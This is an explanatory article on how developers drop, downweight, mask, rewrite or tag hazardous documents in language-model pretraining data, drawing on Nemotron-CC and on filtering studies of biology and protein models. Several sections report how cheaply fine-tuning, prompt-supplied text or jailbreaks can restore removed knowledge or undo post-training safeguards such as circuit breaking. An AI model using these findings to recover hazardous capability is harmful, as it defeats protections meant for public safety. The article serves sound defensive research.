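# Dropping, downweighting or rewriting hazardous documents in pretraining data

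## What can be done with a document once a classifier flags it?

Developers train a large language model in two stages, starting from a neural network with random settings. In pretraining, by far the longer stage, they train the network on an enormous body of text, including web pages, books, code and scientific papers. In post-training, they train it on example conversations, from which it learns to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that removing this knowledge later is difficult.

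A small part of the pretraining text bears on subjects such as biological weapons, and developers who want a model to lack that knowledge can find those documents and delete them. OpenAI did roughly this for an open-weights model (one whose trained network anyone can download). Fortune (2025) quoted the company's model card, which mentions filtering the pretraining data for "hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Details are scarce, and Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told the magazine that the private labs are "incredibly secretive". Developers can instead show the model a document less often, hide part of it, replace it with a rewritten version or attach a warning label, and each method has a different effect on what the model learns.

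### Predicting the next token

During pretraining, a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) trillions of times. At each position in the text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the actual next token had probability $p$, the loss at that position is $-\log p$, which is 0.69 when $p$ is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The training algorithm then shifts the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have made the loss slightly smaller. The model learns facts this way because they help it predict text. For example, it predicts the word after "The capital of Australia is" better if its parameters encode the answer. It picks up tone, prejudice and habits of argument for the same reason.

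Pretraining datasets are too large to read carefully. For example, the Russian technology company Yandex pretrained the model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) on 17.5 trillion tokens. Developers therefore sort documents with classifiers, programs that take a document and return a label or a number. They mostly use small classifiers because the compute needed grows with every document. Developers often have a large model label a sample, then train a small model to imitate the labels. Essential AI did this for the corpus in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025). On a measure of agreement between annotators, its half-billion-parameter classifier came within 3% of the 32-billion-parameter model it was trained to imitate. Labelling 23.6 billion documents still took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 processors.

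Yandex estimated that an 8-billion-parameter classifier would need more than 200,000 GPU-hours to process its whole corpus. It therefore built a cascade in which faster classifiers discard most documents and the large one handles only the remaining 5% or so. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) searched for text related to biological threats, using a first stage that takes even less computation, a list of 6,178 technical terms. Only documents containing at least two of the terms, fewer than 10% of the total, went on to a classifier. The whole procedure used less than 1% as much computation as training.

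A hazard classifier gives each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more likely the document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold, and every document that scores above it is flagged. A false positive is a harmless document above the threshold, and a false negative is a hazardous one below it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. With the same classifier, O'Brien and colleagues removed about 2% of the documents in the final phase of pretraining at a threshold of 0.5, and about 5% at 0.0105. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic chose 0.939 for a different classifier in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), so a threshold means little outside the system it was chosen for.

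### Low quality, offence and hazard

Developers flag text for several reasons, and a conclusion about text flagged for one reason may not hold for text flagged for another. The most common reason is low quality. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) sorted web pages into twenty score buckets and rewrote the worst instead of discarding them. Such pages are garbled, repetitive or badly formatted, but developers don't mind if the model learns what they contain.

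Offensive text is offensive because of how people use words, most of which are common. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a model trained without toxic passages is still trained on the same tokens in other contexts. Specialised technical knowledge is concentrated in fewer documents, so removing them may eliminate it from the training data entirely.

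A document with hazardous technical knowledge can also be polite, accurate and well written, so a quality filter won't catch it and may well favour it. Rathi and Radford saw something similar with medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They trained on web pages selected for educational value because models trained on the less selective collection did poorly on the relevant tests. That selection probably raised the concentration of the medical knowledge they then set out to remove.

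### What a model knows and how it behaves

A developer who treats flagged text may want to reduce the model's knowledge of a subject or improve its behavior when the subject comes up. A treatment can achieve either one without the other. Some models refuse to discuss topics on which they have extensive knowledge, while others answer despite having almost none. For example, one of Rathi and Radford's models, trained on text without the medical content, described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

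Knowledge and behaviour need different tests. To test knowledge, researchers ask the model questions from the forget domain (the subject it should have little knowledge of) and the retain domain (the subjects it should keep), and check that only the forget-domain score falls. To test behaviour, they send harmful requests, often in disguise, and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of requests the model complies with. A model with a low attack success rate can still have full knowledge of the forget domain, and the low rate may not last. O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred or fewer steps of further training consistently undo the existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

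Removing text may work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues conjecture that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of documents, so a model has little left to learn them from once those are removed. Rudeness, or readiness to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise information, and a model can presumably pick it up almost anywhere. They proposed this to reconcile their own results with earlier ones, in which removing toxic text sometimes left models easier to attack. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence similarly, but the two papers share lead authors, so this is not much of an independent check. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a behavioural result that fits the pattern. In its experiments, filtering out existing discussion of AI brought little extra benefit once synthetic documents portraying AI positively had been added to the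 training text.

O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use biological information supplied in the prompt. How knowledge is removed also affects what behaviour a model can be taught afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained several models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model whose pretraining text had its medical tokens blanked out refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did. The model pretrained without medical documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

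### A weight and a transformation

One scheme covers nearly all the treatments. Each document $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ and possibly a transformation, which turns the original text into a new version $\tilde{x}_i$. Training then looks for parameters $\theta$ that minimise the weighted sum of token losses:

$$\sum_i w_i \sum_t m_{i,t}\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_{i,t} \mid \tilde{x}_{i,<t})\bigr]$$

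The inner sum runs over the tokens of a document, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The factor $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for a token that counts towards the loss and 0 for one that doesn't. An ordinary document has weight 1, no transformation and $m_{i,t} = 1$ for every token.

Dropping a document sets its weight to 0. Other text usually takes its place. Chen and colleagues, for example, drew replacements from a larger pool so that their filtered and unfiltered corpora had the same number of examples. Downweighting sets the weight between 0 and 1, say 0.25. A developer can do this by including the document with a one-in-four chance, or by always including it and multiplying its loss by 0.25. Averaged over many documents, the two methods have about the same effect on the parameters. They differ for a fact that appears in only one document, because sampling will most likely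 leave that document out. Weights above 1 are also routine. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a corpus that repeats documents two to seven times based on their quality.

An invented three-sentence document can illustrate the transformations: "Harwick holds a cattle fair every May. Its doctors cure marsh fever with two grams of corvaline. The cure draws visitors from the whole county." In this example, the second sentence is hazardous.

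| Treatment | Weight | What the model receives | What counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping | 1 | All three sentences | All three |
| Dropping | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Downweighting | Between 0 and 1 | All three, less often or at reduced loss | All three |
| Loss masking | 1 | All three | The first and third |
| Redaction | 1 | The first and third, with placeholders between them | The first and third |
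| Rewriting | 1 | A new version, perhaps without the drug and dose | The new version |
| Tagging | 1 | All three, plus a special token that marks unsafe text | All three |

The third sentence shows how loss masking differs from redaction. Under masking, the cure stays in the model's context while the model learns to predict the sentence about visitors, and Rathi and Radford warn that the model might still form a usable representation of the masked subject as a result. Redaction prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. Masking every token of a document has nearly the same effect as dropping it. Minder and colleagues did this for their "filtered" comparison model. They kept the flagged documents in the training batches, so that the batches matched those of the untreated model, but excluded them from the loss.

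Rewriting a document may mean removing hazardous details, such as a dose, or keeping every fact and adding explanation or a warning, which is called recontextualisation. Tagging also keeps the facts. Chen and colleagues object that a model trained on tagged text still acquires the knowledge, and that a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) may bring it out. At best, therefore, tagging changes only how the model behaves.

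Suppression trains the model to be worse at predicting flagged text, and it only loosely fits the categories of dropping, downweighting and rewriting. *DETER* (2026) describes it as an opposing gradient signal, which is roughly equivalent to giving the text a negative weight.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A classifier has 90% recall (the share of hazardous documents that it flags) and 45% precision (the share of its flags that are correct). It flags 900 hazardous documents, which are 45% of its flags, so it flags 900 / 0.45 = 2,000 documents in all. Dropping every flagged document removes 1,100 harmless documents along with the 900 hazardous ones, and leaves 100 hazardous documents in the corpus.

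This classifier errs on only about one harmless document in 900. More than half of its flags are wrong all the same, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 999 to 1. Here is what might happen at other thresholds (the numbers are again invented):

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Flagged | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 80% | 750 | 150 | 400 |
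| Middle | 90% | 45% | 2,000 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Low | 98% | 10% | 9,800 | 8,820 | 20 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one flags 80 more hazardous documents and 7,720 more harmless ones, or nearly 97 harmless documents for each hazardous one.

Real classifiers can look better in testing than on a corpus. The keyword list of O'Brien and colleagues had 98% recall and 44% to 58% precision on test sets in which more than a third of the documents were true hits. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged 8.42% of documents, about 35 million out of 410 million, and the team's own classifier at a threshold of 0.5 confirmed only about a ninth of those. Minder and colleagues had a much stronger model regrade 975 documents that their small classifier had put in its most severe class. The stronger model put 2.7% in that class and rated 61% benign, including safety data sheets and source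 code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it doesn't show how many harmful ones the classifier missed.

A better test score does not guarantee a better filter. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers by F1, which combines precision and recall, on test documents written by a language model. A classifier built on the large model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, and a much smaller one scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so the small classifier scanned it. When the team added the Sonnet classifier as a second step, the resulting model did slightly *better* on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filtering. They suspect that the synthetic test documents resembled real web text too little.

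The harm from a false positive depends on the treatment. Minder and colleagues kept a low threshold despite the poor precision, because their main method adds a short moral reflection to a flagged document and leaves the original text in place. This does little damage to a wrongly flagged document, which deletion would remove altogether. Changing the treatment does not help with false negatives, which, as *DETER* notes, leave documents from the target domain in ordinary pretraining.

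In the example with 2,000 flags, the 100 missed documents keep their full weight of 1, so dropping the flagged documents cuts the total weight on hazardous text from 1,000 to 100. Downweighting them to 0.1 cuts it to 190 and keeps the equivalent of only 110 of the 1,100 harmless documents that were flagged. A weight of 0.5 leaves 550 of hazardous text and 550 of the flagged harmless text. Because the same weight applies to every flagged document, hazardous or harmless, downweighting is on this simple count just a linear compromise between keeping and dropping them. It can do better only if what a model learns from text isn't proportional to how often it sees it.

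## How does Nemotron-CC treat low-scoring web text, and does the method carry over to hazards?

Developers already have options for low-quality web text besides keeping or discarding it. At the chip maker NVIDIA, Su and colleagues built the Nemotron-CC dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers of two earlier datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, had used quality classifiers to discard about 90% of such pages. Models trained on the remainder did well on tests, but it was too little text for the longest training runs, which had reached 15 trillion tokens by 2024. Developers can train a model on the same pages repeatedly, but Su and colleagues cite earlier work that found diminishing returns after four passes. They wanted more usable text from the same archive, and produced a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are original and a language model wrote the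 rest.

### Three classifiers and twenty buckets

Su and colleagues scored every document with three classifiers. They built two by having large language models grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then training a small model on each set of grades. The third was DCLM's existing classifier, trained to pick out text resembling either instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

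Nemotron-CC ranked the documents by each classifier's score and cut each ranking into 20 buckets, numbered 0 to 19, of about 5% each. A document's final bucket is the highest of its three, so a page that lands in buckets 4, 6 and 17 goes into bucket 17. This moves a lot of text into higher buckets. A single classifier puts 35% of documents in buckets 0 to 6, but a document stays there only if all three classifiers put it there. The share that stays would be 35% if the classifiers always agreed, and $0.35^3$, or about 4%, if their rankings were statistically independent. In the finished dataset, these buckets hold 9% of the tokens.

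Su and colleagues took the maximum score because each classifier misses a lot of good text. On one snapshot of the web, DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers both gave high scores to only 10% of the documents that at least one of them scored highly. The three classifiers combined selected nearly twice as much text as the single classifier that selected the most, and a model trained on the combined selection scored slightly better on average.

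A document's rank doesn't show how much it helps a model, so they measured that separately. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was about 70% of the way through its training and trained it for another 50 billion tokens, once for each bucket. The bucket under test supplied 34% of those tokens (17 billion), and the usual mixture supplied the rest. Bucket 19 came out far ahead of all the others, while buckets 12 to 18 differed only marginally. With these results as a guide, they grouped the buckets into five bands:

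| Band | Buckets | Tokens (billions) | Share of tokens | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19 | 553 | 12.6% | Five prompts |
| Medium-high | 18 | 504 | 11.5% | None |
| Medium | 12–17 | 2,023 | 46.2% | None |
| Medium-low | 7–11 | 894 | 20.4% | None |
| Low | 0–6 | 402 | 9.2% | One prompt |

### Rewriting the lowest band

Su and colleagues read samples from each band and found more noise and errors in the low-scoring pages, while the high-scoring ones were mostly well written. They had Mistral NeMo 12B, a mid-sized open-weights model, rewrite the low-scoring pages to get cleaner text and the high-scoring pages to get more text without repeating the same pages.

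Nemotron-CC first split each low-scoring document into segments of whole lines, discarding any single line that was too long. Each segment had to fit in 512 tokens together with the prompt, because the language model left out more detail from longer passages. The model then paraphrased each segment in the style of Wikipedia. Nemotron-CC removed stock openings such as "Here is a paraphrased version", stray formatting and enclosing quotation marks, and discarded results that were incomplete or under 50 tokens. It then joined the remaining passages from each document. The process turned about 403 billion tokens into 336 billion.

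Su and colleagues also used the Wikipedia prompt on high-scoring text, along with four others that asked for question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, a textbook-style restatement of the knowledge in the text, and a list of its facts. The five prompts produced about 1.5 trillion tokens from 451 billion. They did not rewrite the middle bands because they lacked the time and computing resources.

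To test whether rewriting low-quality documents helped, Su and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with the original documents in its mixture and the other with the rewritten versions. Rewriting raised the average over ten benchmarks from 52.5 to 54.0, but the score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from academic and professional subjects, fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suspect that the rewriting introduced misinformation, but they did not check whether the new text was accurate or faithful to the old. The Wikipedia prompt may have contributed, because it lacks the instruction "Do not add or alter details", which they included in the prompt for textbook-style restatement. They trained only one model per mixture, so the drop could also be chance.

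This experiment compares rewriting with keeping, so it provides little evidence about dropping. Another model in the same set comes closer to testing that. Its mixture had less low- and medium-quality text, eight passes over the high-quality documents and no rewriting. It averaged 55.8, with 53.4 on MMLU. Over a trillion tokens, then, repeating high-quality documents worked better than rewriting low-quality ones. Rewriting has a stronger case in longer runs, where high-quality documents run out. But even for their 15-trillion-token model, Su and colleagues list only medium, medium-high and high-quality web text in the first phase, and only high-quality in the second.

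### Do developers still rewrite the worst pages?

The Wikipedia prompt comes from Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrase web pages in four styles, including language a toddler could follow and questions and answers. They then trained new models on equal amounts of original and paraphrased text, which made pretraining about three times faster. They didn't select pages by quality. They relied on the paraphrases preserving the facts, and capped passages at 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when paraphrased. They concluded that paraphrases can't give a model new knowledge and only help it learn faster.

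Wikipedia-style rewriting has had mixed results in later studies. Maini and colleagues had already got better results from questions and answers, which averaged 45.0 on tests of specialised knowledge, against 40.8 for the Wikipedia style. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that adding Wikipedia-style rewrites improved on the source pages alone, but not on DCLM's ordinary web text. Yu and Xiong (2025) found in *RePro* that Wikipedia-style rewrites lowered the average score of their largest models, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

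Other methods get more out of discarded pages. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter model treat each page as a first draft, work out its purpose and write a better version. They kept only the top-scoring 10% of the rewrites, about 82% of which came from pages that a quality filter would have discarded. Adding these rewrites to good web text raised average scores by 1.0, 1.3 and 2.5 points for models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. A page's quality score barely predicted the score of its rewrite (rank correlation 0.179). However, the rewriter could fill gaps and expand on points, so some of the benefit may have come from what the large model already knew.

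Yu and Xiong tested how much fidelity to the original text matters. They trained small rewriters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. One reward was for quality, and three were for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. The rewrites kept about 95% of the key points in the original pages. For a 400-million-parameter model, the full method raised the average score from 19.0 to 21.7, on a scale where random guessing gets 0. Without the three fidelity rewards, it reached only 19.5. This is the best evidence that quality rewrites work because they preserve the original's information.

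Results differ somewhat on how much low-quality pages are worth after rewriting. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on Portuguese text. Adding rewrites of high-quality pages gained 3.4 points over repeating the same pages, while adding rewrites of low-quality pages gained only about 0.5. Niklaus and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they replaced half of a high-quality corpus with tutorials rewritten from low-quality pages, which raised the score from 11.8 to 13.0.

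The two results are more consistent than they seem, because Almeida and colleagues mixed their rewrites of low-quality pages with low-quality originals. When Niklaus and colleagues did the same, they got 9.6, not much above the 8.8 for the raw pages. In both studies, rewriting better pages gave better results. The data-curation company DatologyAI also reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that high-quality sources make better rewrites, though it sells this kind of work.

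NVIDIA also seems to have stopped training on low-scoring pages, which it had rewritten for Nemotron-CC. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used only web text from the medium, medium-high and high bands. It also extended the five prompts to the medium-high band, which yielded 2.1 trillion new tokens. The web data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) consists of original pages from those three bands, plus rewritten text labeled medium and high. Neither report lists any low-band text, original or rewritten. NVIDIA gives no reason, but one may be that the same rewriting effort helps more on better pages, as the experiments above suggest.

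### What changes when the text is hazardous

A web page might give the invented cure from Harwick as "marsh fever?? corvaline 2 g CLICK HERE". A good rewrite for quality would turn this into a clear sentence with the drug and the dose. Su and colleagues and Maini and colleagues both cut documents into short segments to avoid losing such details. If the dose is the hazardous part, a rewrite that keeps it fails to remove the hazard, even if it reads better.

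A developer can't fix this by reversing the reward for fidelity, because the page may also mention the cattle fair, and that should survive. The rewriter would have to identify the hazardous key points and remove only those, whereas a quality rewriter can follow one rule for the whole page. The later section on rewriting hazardous text covers whether a model can remove points selectively.

A developer also can't count on careless rewriting to remove hazardous knowledge. Almeida and colleagues found that the score for general knowledge fell from 48.2 to 44.8 when they added rewrites of high-quality pages, and they suggest that rewriting may distort facts. But this damage is partial and affects harmless facts too. If 20 documents contain the same hazardous fact, and each rewrite has an independent 90% chance of losing it, the chance that at least one rewrite keeps it is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about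 88%. One surviving copy may or may not be enough for a model to learn the fact.

Quality rewriting can make the problem worse. An accurate, well-written hazardous document is likely to land in the high band, where Su and colleagues applied all five prompts and generated about 3.4 new tokens for each original token. The model would then be trained on the same facts in several forms, including condensed lists and questions, and it may learn facts faster from such compact text. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems and FAQs without filtering by topic. If their source data had included a page of hazardous instructions, they would have prompted a model to write a step-by-step tutorial based on it. It therefore makes sense to run the hazard classifier before any quality rewriting, so that hazardous pages can be caught before they are rewritten into several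 versions.

**Missed documents** can also do more harm when a developer is filtering for hazards rather than quality. In the bucket tests, it made very little difference whether 17 billion tokens came from bucket 12 or bucket 18, so a classifier that confuses those buckets does almost no harm. A single misclassified garbled page matters even less, because quality is averaged over a huge amount of text and small mistakes mostly have little effect. Hazardous knowledge can depend on a few documents, and a single missed document could contain the step a model lacks. That won't always matter, since a model may need many copies to learn a fact, or may find the same fact in text that nobody flagged. But a developer can't tell whether a miss mattered from the average score on a general benchmark.

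The main reason to save low-quality text is also much weaker for hazardous text. NVIDIA needed trillions of tokens, and strict quality filters were discarding nine pages in ten. O'Brien and colleagues removed only 2% to 5% of documents in the last phase of pretraining when they filtered for biological threats, and a developer can usually replace that much text. A milder treatment than dropping might still be justified because of the particular content it would save, such as ordinary biology in wrongly flagged documents or harmless passages in correctly flagged ones.

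### Taking the maximum of several hazard scores

Nemotron-CC takes the maximum of several quality scores, so one high score is enough to keep a document out of the low band. If the scores measured hazard, one high score would be enough to flag the document. A developer who preferred to err towards keeping text, as Su and colleagues did, would have to take the minimum.

Suppose we run three classifiers on the earlier corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them hazardous. Each classifier misses 10% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent.

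| Rule for flagging | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 100 | 9,990 |
| Any of the three (maximum) | 1 | About 29,700 |
| All three (minimum) | 271 | About 1 |

Taking the maximum score nearly eliminates misses, but it flags about 3% of the corpus, and roughly 97% of those flags are wrong. Dropping everything flagged would therefore remove a lot of harmless text to catch 99 more hazardous documents. The maximum looks much better if the treatment does little damage to harmless documents, so developers have to choose the rule for combining scores and the treatment together.

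Real classifiers don't make independent mistakes, so the gain would be smaller than in the table. Three classifiers trained on similar examples might all miss a hazardous document with unusual wording. NVIDIA found a similar shared weakness in its quality scoring when *Nemotron 3 Nano* was already in training. Some adverts and everyday conversations translated into English from other languages were getting high scores. Before releasing the dataset, NVIDIA ran another filter, which used a language model and removed about 10.6% of the tokens.

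### Testing score bands by what they teach

The bucket test is probably the part of Nemotron-CC that carries over best. A developer could continue training a partly trained model on documents from one band of hazard scores at a time, then test it on questions from the forget domain. This would show which bands add hazardous knowledge. A band that barely changed the answers might need no treatment, even if its documents contained many worrying terms.

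This test has practical problems. Su and colleagues used 17 billion tokens from each bucket, and the entire corpus may contain far less text than that on a narrow hazard. Repeating the available text would exaggerate how much the model learns from it in a normal run. The developer would also be deliberately teaching a model hazardous material, so it would be safer to develop the method on a stand-in such as medicine. And because the test measures a whole band at once, a band could look harmless on average even if one document in it contains the crucial detail.

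## What does dropping hazardous documents achieve, and what does it cost?

Dropping has more evidence behind it than any other treatment, so it is the baseline for judging the others. When the goal is to reduce a model's hazardous knowledge, downweighting or rewriting a flagged document makes sense only if it works about as well as dropping the document and preserves something useful that dropping would lose.

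### How much knowledge goes missing

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion had extra scientific papers and instruction examples. They trained one model on all of this data. For the "strong filter" model, they dropped every document that their keyword list flagged, including 9.36% of documents in the last phase. The "weak filter" was still quite aggressive. That model was trained on the same filtered web text in the first phase, and in the last phase they dropped about half as many documents, only those that their classifier, built on the small language model ModernBERT, also flagged.

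O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the raw score overstates what a model knows. They therefore made two harder versions. For one, they removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer options alone. For the other, they compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

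| Training text | Harder multiple choice | Answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

Counting only points above chance, the weak filter halved the multiple-choice score and cut the other score by about 84%. The strong filter brought the other score down to chance. The filtered models might have done badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice biology questions. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a filtered model further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after running the keyword filter over them. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them remained, which suggests that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

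Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect when they dropped text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report this as a 33% relative reduction in performance on harmful questions, which is relative to the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin over chance (25%). If the ±0.4 they give for each score is a standard error, the reduction could easily be anywhere from 28% to 39%.

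The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter, on the full WMDP-Bio test, gives a reduction of 42% (accuracy fell from 52.8% to 41.2%). That isn't far from Anthropic's 33%, but O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model started nearly 28 points above chance, while Anthropic's started only 8.7 points above it. A model that scores so close to chance knows very little about the subject, so Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence about what dropping would do to a more capable model. Chen and colleagues also tried a range of thresholds and reported the 33% for one of them, so it may slightly overstate the effect.

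### Does dropping work better on larger models?

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and several universities tested this in October 2026 on protein models, which resemble language models but learn to fill in hidden letters in sequences of amino acids. Developers often release these models openly and leave viral proteins out of the training data as a precaution. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

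In one of their tests, a model ranks mutations by their effect, and the team measures how well its ranking correlates with laboratory measurements (1 is perfect). From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For all other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from scale as unfiltered ones on viral proteins, and 99% as much on other proteins. The 36% figure is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%, and the team trained only one model per configuration. But the damage from filtering grew with model size on all three of their tests, so experiments on small models may understate how well dropping works on large ones.

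They also varied how much they dropped. With 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 4.8% of all entries, 42 times as many as the narrowest (0.11%), but did only 1.6 times as much damage to performance on viral proteins. Most of the effect came from a small part of the data, which is encouraging for precise filters and fits O'Brien and colleagues' conjecture that specialised knowledge depends on a small subset of the training text. When Maiwald and colleagues dropped only some viral families, performance on the others stayed mostly intact.

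### How cheaply can someone restore the knowledge?

Anyone who downloads an open-weights model can train it further on the missing subject. The effort this takes is measured as the fine-tuning data or compute a treated model needs to match an untreated one on that subject.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 papers from the collection behind the WMDP-Bio questions, making two passes for a total of 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. They also attacked unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of fine-tuning returned those models to the level of the unprotected model. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection, but it had no effect on the filtered models' scores.

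O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models improved when trained on the biology papers but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model. They call this tamper resistance rather than robustness because they expect enough good data would overcome it.

In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the withheld sequences, and performance on viral proteins recovered almost entirely at every model size. The most expensive recovery, for a 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, which they price at $47 to $79. The two smallest models had recovered by the first check. The cost of recovery rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has shown that yet.

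These results conflict less than they seem to. The protein models recovered within 1.4 billion tokens, about 0.4% of the 315 billion used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues stopped at 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of their 550 billion. A longer attack on their models might well have closed the gap. It would also have been cheap, since Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the original fine-tuning runs would cost about $50.

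Compute is not much of a barrier, so the disagreement is about data. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, but the $80 doesn't include the work of finding and selecting them. Good text on a hazardous subject may be harder to collect. O'Brien and colleagues say that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect a set with truly hazardous content to need even scarcer expertise. However, a developer who drops documents ends up with a file of exactly the text that an attacker would want, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release theirs.

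An attacker may be able to supply the missing information in the prompt instead of retraining the model. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore look up some of what it lacks, although the user could usually run the same search.

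Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering these questions, but no combination of defences worked when the models were fine-tuned and then asked questions with the abstract supplied. This weakness probably isn't a reason to prefer downweighting or rewriting a document, since neither would stop a model from using a copy of it in the prompt.

### What happens to the useful text?

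Both of O'Brien and colleagues' filters dropped many harmless documents. The few documents they sampled from the weak filter's removals in the last phase included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article on a cancelled basketball tournament, a programmer's question about protecting code, and a French translation exercise that mentioned drought monitoring. The keyword list had wrongly flagged all of these, and the classifier that was supposed to catch such mistakes missed them.

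Yet the general scores in the table barely moved. The weak filter lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and the strong filter by 1.7. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Scores on that test seem to move a lot for unrelated reasons (they rose by 8 to 10 points after the extra multiple-choice practice), so the higher average isn't good evidence that filtering helps. O'Brien and colleagues think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

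If dropping hazardous documents barely lowers scores on general tests, graded treatments such as downweighting can't do much better on those tests. But O'Brien and colleagues replaced the dropped documents with others that contained the listed terms and that the classifier had cleared, to keep the amount of science roughly constant. Scores might fall further if a developer used random web pages instead.

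The losses are also likely to be concentrated in subjects close to the hazardous material. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm to ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in those subjects or in prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. Any advantage of a milder treatment would therefore have to show up in subjects close to the forget domain, such as ordinary virology or public health, and on detailed questions that aren't in a broad exam.

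### Skewed data and how to correct it

Filtering can change the balance of the remaining data as well as the amount. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, conclude that filters for harmful content make groups vulnerable to discrimination even less visible in training data. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, they applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed, by gender and by origin. They classed origin as either Western or "post-colonial", which covers people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

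Filtering with a widely used list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences mentioning Western women and 2.3% of those mentioning Western men. All three toxicity classifiers also removed more mentions of women than of men overall, though each removed less than 1% of any group. Sexual content explains part of this difference. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, but it wasn't among the most common in the unfiltered samples.

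The word list would slightly lower women's share of all mentions, from about 21.5% to 21.2%. The evidence on origin is mixed, since the list removed a smaller proportion of mentions of post-colonial men (1.6%) than of Western men. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained no models, so they don't show whether a skew of this size changes how a model behaves.

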